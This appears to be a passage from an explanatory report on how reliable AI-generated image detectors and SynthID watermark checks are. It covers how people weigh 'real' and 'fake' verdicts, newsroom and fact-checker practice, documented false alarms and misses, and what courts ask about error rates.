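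Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, was therefore the smaller problem in these tasks. The AI disagreed with people's own answers in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At the observed rates, people ended up with the right answer in 17 or 18 of the 34, compared with 21 if they had always followed the AI and 13 if they had always ignored it. But the AI systems were right 77% of the time overall, much more often than most detectors are on fakes from new generators.

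People may also treat the two verdicts differently. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that participants in a lie detection study wrongly rejected a model's confident accusations. Participants advised by a strong model reached an AUC of 0.76, while the model alone reached 0.90. With a weak model, they reached 0.57, against 0.54 for the model alone. If people respond to image detectors the same way, they will discount confident "fake" verdicts, which are among those that deserve the most weight. Lie detection is a different task, though, and people may be less reluctant to call a picture fake than to call a person a liar.

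### Fakes that carry no warning

On social media, people usually see a detector's result only as a label on flagged images. A missed fake has no label, and users may take that as a sign that it passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this pattern with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*, where attaching warnings to some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. The two experiments involved 6,739 US residents, according to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, and adding "Verified" tags to true stories removed the effect.

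The inference is partly reasonable. If a platform labels some fakes, a missing label amounts to a "real" verdict. With the detector in the earlier example, a missing label should lower a suspicion of 10% to 6%, and readers go wrong when they lower it much further. Explaining the labelling policy may not prevent this, since *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after such an explanation.

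Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested something similar with AI images. Their 1,354 participants judged whether the claims in 24 simulated social media posts were true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made false claims. One group saw no labels, one saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

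People in the two labelled groups were better at rejecting false claims with AI images than people who saw no labels. They were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, most of which had no label, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Participants seem to have used the labels as a shortcut for judging the claims, even though a label only describes how an image was made.

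The labels had small effects. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels than without, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that labels make people more likely to believe misinformation with unlabelled AI images, but their evidence is somewhat indirect. The group with some wrong labels rejected fewer false claims with AI images than the correctly labelled group, but that could be just because a third of those images lacked a helpful warning. To show that missed fakes gain credibility, the researchers would need to compare the unlabelled images in that group with the same images in the group that saw no labels. The result for human-made images is closer to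 such a test and points to an implied truth effect. An earlier study of AI labels on headlines, by Altay and Gilardi, found no such effect.

Participants could not tell when the system had missed an AI image. In the correctly labelled group, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none. In the group where a third of the AI images had no label, 72% said so. User complaints are therefore a poor measure of how many fakes a platform's detector misses.

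An explicit "real" verdict from a tool might have a stronger effect than a missing label, especially on someone who uploaded the picture to get an answer. None of these experiments tested that with still images.

### How well people judge without a detector

The value of a weak verdict depends on what the user would have believed without it. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

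Other studies give a wide range of results, largely because they used different images. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* describes research in which people correctly judged five images in six. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft, reports 62% accuracy across about 287,000 judgements in an online quiz. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, measured 54% accuracy among 165 people who judged deliberately difficult Midjourney images. For faces, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies and concludes that untrained people are often close to chance on high-quality fakes.

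Subject matter makes a large difference too. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI labels, participants who reported high AI literacy saw three generated images: 27 recognised the one with obvious flaws as AI-generated, 15 recognised the photorealistic person and only 9 recognised the satellite image. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people correctly identified 58% of AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of those of special scenes. Accuracy fell further after the images were sent over the internet or re-digitised.

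Most people in that last study said they tended to guess "AI" when they couldn't decide. Yet those who judged the special scenes labelled 60% of the fakes real. If they described their habits accurately, they must have missed most of those fakes because they felt fairly sure the images were real, and people who feel sure have little reason to run a detector. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) also suggests that confidence is a poor guide, since its participants were as confident about fake videos as about real ones but judged the fakes less accurately.

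Evidence that training helps people spot fakes is mixed. Pal (2026), in *What happens when AI detectors fail?*, reports researchers' view that structured training can dramatically improve people's ability to spot fake faces. A meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) summarises, found only modest gains from brief training or feedback. It also found manipulated videos harder to identify than authentic ones, so people, like most detectors, tend to mistake fakes for real more often than the reverse.

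### When overruling a detector helps

A person's judgement also has a likelihood ratio. If an untrained person correctly identifies 54% of fakes and 54% of real images, their "fake" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.54 / 0.46, or 1.2. The professional investigator in the test of free tools had 94% recall and 93% specificity, which gives a ratio of about 13. The table combines each person's verdict with that of the detector from the earlier example, in cases where the two disagree.

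| Verdicts | Chance of a fake, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Detector "real", no second opinion | 36% | 6% |
| Detector "real", untrained person "fake" | 40% | 7% |
| Detector "real", investigator "fake" | 88% | 45% |
| Detector "fake", no second opinion | 87% | 43% |
| Detector "fake", untrained person "real" | 85% | 39% |
| Detector "fake", investigator "real" | 31% | 5% |

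An untrained person's impression that a picture is real or fake hardly changes the probability that it is fake. When the initial suspicion is 50%, the investigator's judgement outweighs the detector's, whichever of the two favours fake. When it is 10%, a picture that the investigator judges fake but the detector labels real is still slightly more likely to be real. That is a good reason to keep investigating, but not enough to publish an accusation.

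The calculation assumes that the person judged the picture before seeing the verdict and that the person and the detector make their mistakes independently. In the free-tool test, the investigator misjudged 9 of the 150 images and DecopyAI misjudged 51. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to misjudge about three of the same images, and they did both misjudge three. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that this investigator and this detector tended to misjudge the same images.

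For the general public, a low-recall detector could reduce the number of fakes that people catch. Suppose people recognise 54% of fakes unaided and respond to advice that contradicts their judgement at the average rates that Berger and colleagues found. When the detector correctly flags a fake, 34% of those who had missed it change their minds, and the share who get it right rises to 70%. When the detector labels a fake as real, 20% of those who had recognised it change their minds, and the share falls to 43%. With a detector that has 48% recall, people then catch 56% of fakes, two percentage points more than they would unaided. With 30% recall they catch 51%. Below a recall of about 41%, people catch fewer fakes with the detector than without it.

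This estimate is rough because the response rates come mostly from tasks other than spotting deepfakes. It also leaves out real photographs, where a detector with high specificity would prevent some false accusations. But it shows that people can resist most bad advice and still do worse with a detector that misses many fakes.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and that a second person decide when they disagree. Across the ten datasets, this was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was correct, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted correct advice that contradicted their own judgement.

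The method is risky for images from unseen generators. Compared with giving people advice, it improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the AI was right and reduced it by about 12 points when the AI was wrong. On those averages, it does worse than advice if the AI is right less than about 53% of the time, and many detectors catch far fewer than half of the fakes from new generators. It also did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on deceptive hotel reviews, where people's unaided accuracy was 51%. The public's accuracy on recent images is not much better, at 54%, so the method suits trained reviewers more than ordinary users.

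Practitioners can also pool the judgements of many people. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) had 271 people each rate 20 silent five-second clips from a set that included fakes made by eight recent methods. The pooled ratings had an AUC of 0.93, higher than any detector tested, with 99% precision and 71% recall. However, video offers motion clues that a still image lacks, and even with those clues people did poorly on the best fakes.

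## Surveys, cases and guidance from newsrooms and investigations

Journalists checking a suspicious picture or video usually consult people and sources before turning to a detector. In a role-play study by Sohrawardi, Hickerson and colleagues, 24 US journalists worked through invented breaking-news stories involving suspicious videos, which they could run through DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for them. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), participants first tried traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and turned to the detector after hitting an obstacle or running short of time.

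A few participants relied on the detector too much, especially when its result matched their first impression. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, adds that some also relied on it too much when their other checks were inconclusive. When the detector contradicted those checks, participants often became less certain, and some grew suspicious of other characters in the story.

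A detector with low recall will often reinforce the mistaken impression that a fake is real. In the test of free tools, DecopyAI labeled 52% of fakes as real. At that rate, a journalist who mistook a fake for a real photograph would have about an even chance of getting the same wrong answer from the detector.

### How fact-checkers read scores and disagreements

Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents in June and July 2024. The fact-checkers felt they needed detection tools, if only to confirm their intuitions. One, from India, described being about 50% sure that something was AI-generated and becoming more confident when the tool gave the same result. It is reasonable to become more confident after a "fake" verdict, but a "real" verdict from the same tool would usually deserve much less weight.

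Four of the ten did not understand how tools calculate confidence scores or how to interpret them. One asked how a confidence of 65 differed from one of 74. For an image from an unfamiliar generator, the calibration results described earlier suggest there may be no meaningful difference. Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical and that he wanted the reasons for the uncertainty.

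Five of the fact-checkers ran the same file through several tools or looked for a better copy of it. When two low-recall detectors disagree, the combined result usually favours "fake". Suppose both have 48% recall and 93% specificity and make their errors independently. One "fake" and one "real" verdict together have a likelihood ratio of 6.9 × 0.56, or about 3.8, which raises the probability that the image is fake from 50% to 79%. A second "real" verdict, from a third such detector, lowers it only to 68%, so a majority vote would be wrong more often than right in this case. The figures would be different for detectors that share blind spots.

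Some participants preferred free tools because readers could repeat the check themselves. But free tools may miss more fakes. Some paid services have caught a far larger share of fakes than the three free classifiers described earlier, although the tests used different images.

Both studies are small, and neither measures how often practitioners accept a wrong verdict or how common fakes are among the pictures they check. *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. This is only a rough guide, because the figure covers more than images and describes what Full Fact chose to check. If a quarter of a newsroom's disputed images were fake, a "real" verdict from DecopyAI would lower the probability of a fake from 25% to 16%, and a "fake" verdict would raise it to 70%.

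### Misses by detectors built for another kind of fake

Some of the clearest documented misses come from tests on images that the testers already knew were fake. In February 2024, shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente of the human rights organisation WITNESS tested free and low-cost detectors for the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*. One detector labelled a screenshot from a deepfake video of Vladimir Putin as likely to be real. Its developers had trained it to detect AI-generated images, but the video was a face swap.

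Another tool was a browser plugin for spotting fake profile pictures made by GANs. It did well on GAN portraits, probably because features such as the eyes always appear in the same place. But it classified a Midjourney picture, which need not follow that layout, as likely to be a real person.

The testers also made their own partial fakes. They used DALL-E 2 to replace a car with a tank in a news photograph of Ukrainian refugees, and a detector classified the result as unlikely to be AI-generated. They added smoke and extended the buildings in a photograph of soldiers in the Gaza war, and a detector failed to flag that image too. When tested on screenshots from videos in which AI avatars supported a military coup in West Africa, detectors classified more than half as not AI-generated.

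Vendors have had more than two years to improve these tools, so the tests are weak evidence of their current recall. The same mistake is still easy to make because some services use separate models for face swaps and wholly generated images. An investigator should find out which kinds of fake a tool covers before reading its verdict, because a "real" verdict looks the same whether or not the tool checked for the right traces.

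### Establishing the truth when tools disagree

WITNESS also runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes a case from Mexico in which journalists ran several public detectors on an original photograph and a suspected deepfake. The results conflicted, and one detector flagged the original as manipulated. The force's experts, who had better tools, concluded that the suspected deepfake was manipulated.

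In another case, detectors disagreed about a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier balancing on his prosthetic limbs. The experts disregarded the scores and instead traced related accounts, looked for images in a similar style and used other image analysis tools. They concluded that the photograph was authentic.

Checking against independent footage can also expose a false alarm. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, describes a video of a café that Hive classified as AI-generated. Other pictures and videos of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Someone had apparently blurred the background with a filter or light edit, which may have triggered the verdict.

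Such methods need something to compare the file with. A fact-checker can look for other pictures of a public event, but a private scene may have only one witness and one file. According to anlen and Wojciak, proving that a file wasn't manipulated is harder than finding manipulation. In their example, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake. The force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic but struggled to provide evidence for this.

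### SynthID and the meaning of a missing watermark

Unlike the detectors discussed so far, SynthID relies on an invisible watermark. Google's image tools add it to the pictures they generate or edit, and a separate program looks for it. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed.

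If a watermark detector finds no watermark, the picture may be a photograph, an image from a generator that doesn't add one, or an image whose watermark has become unreadable. A trained classifier can sometimes recognise a fake from a new generator because its traces resemble familiar ones, but a watermark detector can't recognise even a crude fake if it comes from a generator that doesn't add the watermark it looks for.

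The value of each result depends on three quantities. Let s be the share of fakes from tools that add the watermark, d the share of those in which the detector finds it, and f the share of real images in which it wrongly reports one:

LR(watermark found) = s × d / f

LR(no watermark found) = (1 − s × d) / (1 − f)

Suppose half of the fakes come from participating tools, and the detector finds the watermark in 90% of those and wrongly reports a watermark in 0.1% of real images. A reported watermark then has a likelihood ratio of 450, and a missing one has a ratio of 0.55, about the same as DecopyAI's "real" verdict. If the false-alarm rate is 5% instead, the ratio for a reported watermark falls to 9. These rates are invented, but they show that false alarms can make a reported watermark much weaker evidence. Generators outside the scheme don't add the watermark, so its absence is no evidence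 against a fake from one of them.

The set of participating tools also changes. In July 2026, Google's chatbot Gemini could recognise only the watermarks of Google's own tools, and OpenAI had a separate checker. On 7 October, Google opened a public website for checking files, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The website also covers OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). A missing watermark therefore rules out more sources on the new website than it did in Gemini in July.

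#### A fault in the software around the detector

Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, investigated a SynthID error that was not caused by the image. His fact-checking organisation, Lead Stories, had asked Gemini about a video several times and received contradictory answers. To find the cause, he made a picture and a short video with Gemini and took a real photograph and video with a phone.

He opened four separate chats, uploaded one file in each and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. He then uploaded a second file to each chat, a real one after an AI-generated one or the reverse, and repeated the question. Every time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file, so it wrongly reported a watermark in the real files uploaded second and none in the AI-generated ones. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files.

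Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this. Until then, the safe procedure was to start a new chat for every file. Running a file of known origin through the same procedure is a simple way to catch such faults with any detector.

Two earlier reports had described problems. In January, The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check a doctored photograph that the White House had posted on X. Its first answer was that Google's AI tools had manipulated the image, and its third was that they had not made it. In February, the journalist Georg Berg reported to Google that SynthID was flagging his photographs. Berg (2026) says these were authentic RAW files, the unprocessed data from a camera's sensor, which he had edited with masking tools in Adobe Lightroom. His report is a first-hand account of a false alarm, but not an independent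 test.

#### The false alarms of October 2026

Two weeks after Google opened the detector's public website, an investigation by Full Fact (2026) found that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said the labels were wrong. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The evidence that the five images were real is fairly good but not conclusive. Politicians have an interest in denying that they used AI, and someone who posts a picture may not know how an assistant edited it. Full Fact calls the images "apparently real" in its headline. Google has decided to update the tool, which suggests that at least some of the labels were wrong. The original camera files or independent pictures of the same events would be stronger evidence. Five cases can't show how often the detector makes this mistake, since that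 depends on how many real images people checked.

A correct detection can also mislead. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* cites Google as saying that a watermark can't show whether AI created a whole picture or only modified an existing one. A photograph of a real event might carry the watermark because someone used AI to tidy up the background, so the investigator still has to find out what changed and whether it matters.

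### Reviewing only the flagged images

WITNESS, the Tow Center and Rettinger and colleagues broadly agree that practitioners should not treat a detector's result as final. Between them, they recommend using detectors to sort cases, combining several kinds of tool, recording versions and dates, and having a person review the results. Each practice reduces some errors more than others.

Rettinger and colleagues suggest using a classifier for triage and sending the images it flags for further analysis. This removes false alarms but cannot recover missed fakes, because nobody re-examines the images the classifier labels real. In their test, DecopyAI flagged 47 of the 150 images, 43 of them fake, and labelled another 47 fakes real. Further analysis of the flagged images could have corrected the four false alarms but not the 47 missed fakes.

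The investigator who judged the same images by eye made only three of the same errors as DecopyAI, and so must have recognised at least 44 of the 47 fakes the tool missed, which the triage rule would also have missed.

The next table applies the same rates to a newsroom with 1,000 images, 100 of them fake. It assumes that the reviewer is as accurate as that investigator, makes errors independently of the detector and spends 43 seconds on each image.

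| Procedure | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 48 | 63 | None |
| Reviewer checks only flagged images | 45 | 4 | 1.3 hours |
| Reviewer checks only "real" verdicts | 97 | 122 | 10.6 hours |
| Reviewer checks everything and decides | 94 | 63 | 11.9 hours |

Checking only the images a detector flags nearly eliminates false accusations and takes about a ninth of the time needed to check everything, but it misses more than half of the fakes. A platform that removes posts automatically might accept those misses, since it could never review every upload. An investigator with one disputed picture saves almost no time by skipping further checks when the detector labels it real.

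A newsroom that can't review every picture could choose which unflagged ones to check by their importance. The journalists in the role-play study already checked high-impact videos more thoroughly. Choosing by detector score would help less, because the free classifiers gave missed fakes nearly the same scores as real photographs.

Checking a random sample of "real" verdicts would also help the newsroom estimate how many fakes it misses. In the example, a random 100 of the 889 unflagged images would contain about six fakes, which implies about 52 in all. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate, and the count leaves out any fakes the reviewer can't recognise. But without such checks, a newsroom will learn about misses only when someone else exposes them.

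### The other rules for using detectors

Combining tools works best when they rely on different evidence. A second classifier may miss the same fakes as the first, as the tests on circulated images showed. A watermark check, a reverse image search and a call to the photographer can each fail, but for different reasons. The Reuters Institute also recommends working out where a picture was taken and analysing its shadows. None of these methods requires a detector trained on the generator's images, although a reverse image search may find nothing if the fake is new.

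Running more checks also makes false alarms more likely, so investigators need to decide in advance what each result would change. Otherwise they may keep running tools until one confirms what they already believe. The overreliance in the role-play study makes this a realistic concern.

Recording the tool's version, the date and the exact file allows a later check to catch a fake that the first one missed. Google changed its SynthID tools in July and at least twice in October, so two results from the same year may not be comparable. Vendors also retrain classifiers, so if a detector judged a picture "real" soon after a generator's release, the check is worth repeating a few months later if the picture still matters. Some fact-checkers told WITNESS that they overlook maintenance when they judge a tool and don't return to one that has not been useful. They could keep using a tool whose developers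 have stopped updating it, or miss improvements to one they had abandoned.

Human review works best when the reviewer judges the image before seeing the detector's score. WITNESS's experts found through their own analysis that their detector had raised a false alarm on an audio recording of Ghana's president. Reviewers with less expertise may add little, since the public recognises recent AI images only slightly more often than chance. Reviewers also need to be able to give no verdict. Some of WITNESS's experts declined cases when the file was too poor for a reliable result.

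The TRIED benchmark is a checklist aimed mainly at developers and policymakers. It covers whether a tool works on low-quality files, explains its results, is accessible and fair, stays up to date and fits into a wider verification process. It also includes advice against the labels "real" and "fake", which may be its most useful suggestion for the errors described here. "No known signs of AI generation found" more accurately describes what many detectors establish, and users are less likely to take it as proof that a picture is genuine.

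The Tow Center's guide recommends strong scepticism towards detectors in general. This is sound advice for a beginner, but it treats the two verdicts too similarly, since a "fake" verdict is usually much stronger evidence than a "real" one. The Reuters Institute comes closer to this distinction when it warns that a picture can be synthetic even if a tool finds no signs of AI.

### What courts ask about error rates

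US federal courts ask the same questions more formally. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors judges may consider. A proposed Rule 707 would extend Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and under the normal rulemaking timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

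A single accuracy figure would not answer the question about error rates, because the relevant rate depends on the verdict. A party that challenges a photograph with a "fake" verdict needs to show how often the detector flags real images of that kind, while a party that supports one with a "real" verdict needs to show how often it misses fakes, preferably similar fakes in similarly processed files. A perfect result on a small test, such as Hive's on the 21 real photographs in VendorBench-100, can still leave considerable doubt. If the vendor has retrained the detector since the test, the court also needs evidence that the measured error rate still applies to the version that examined the disputed image.
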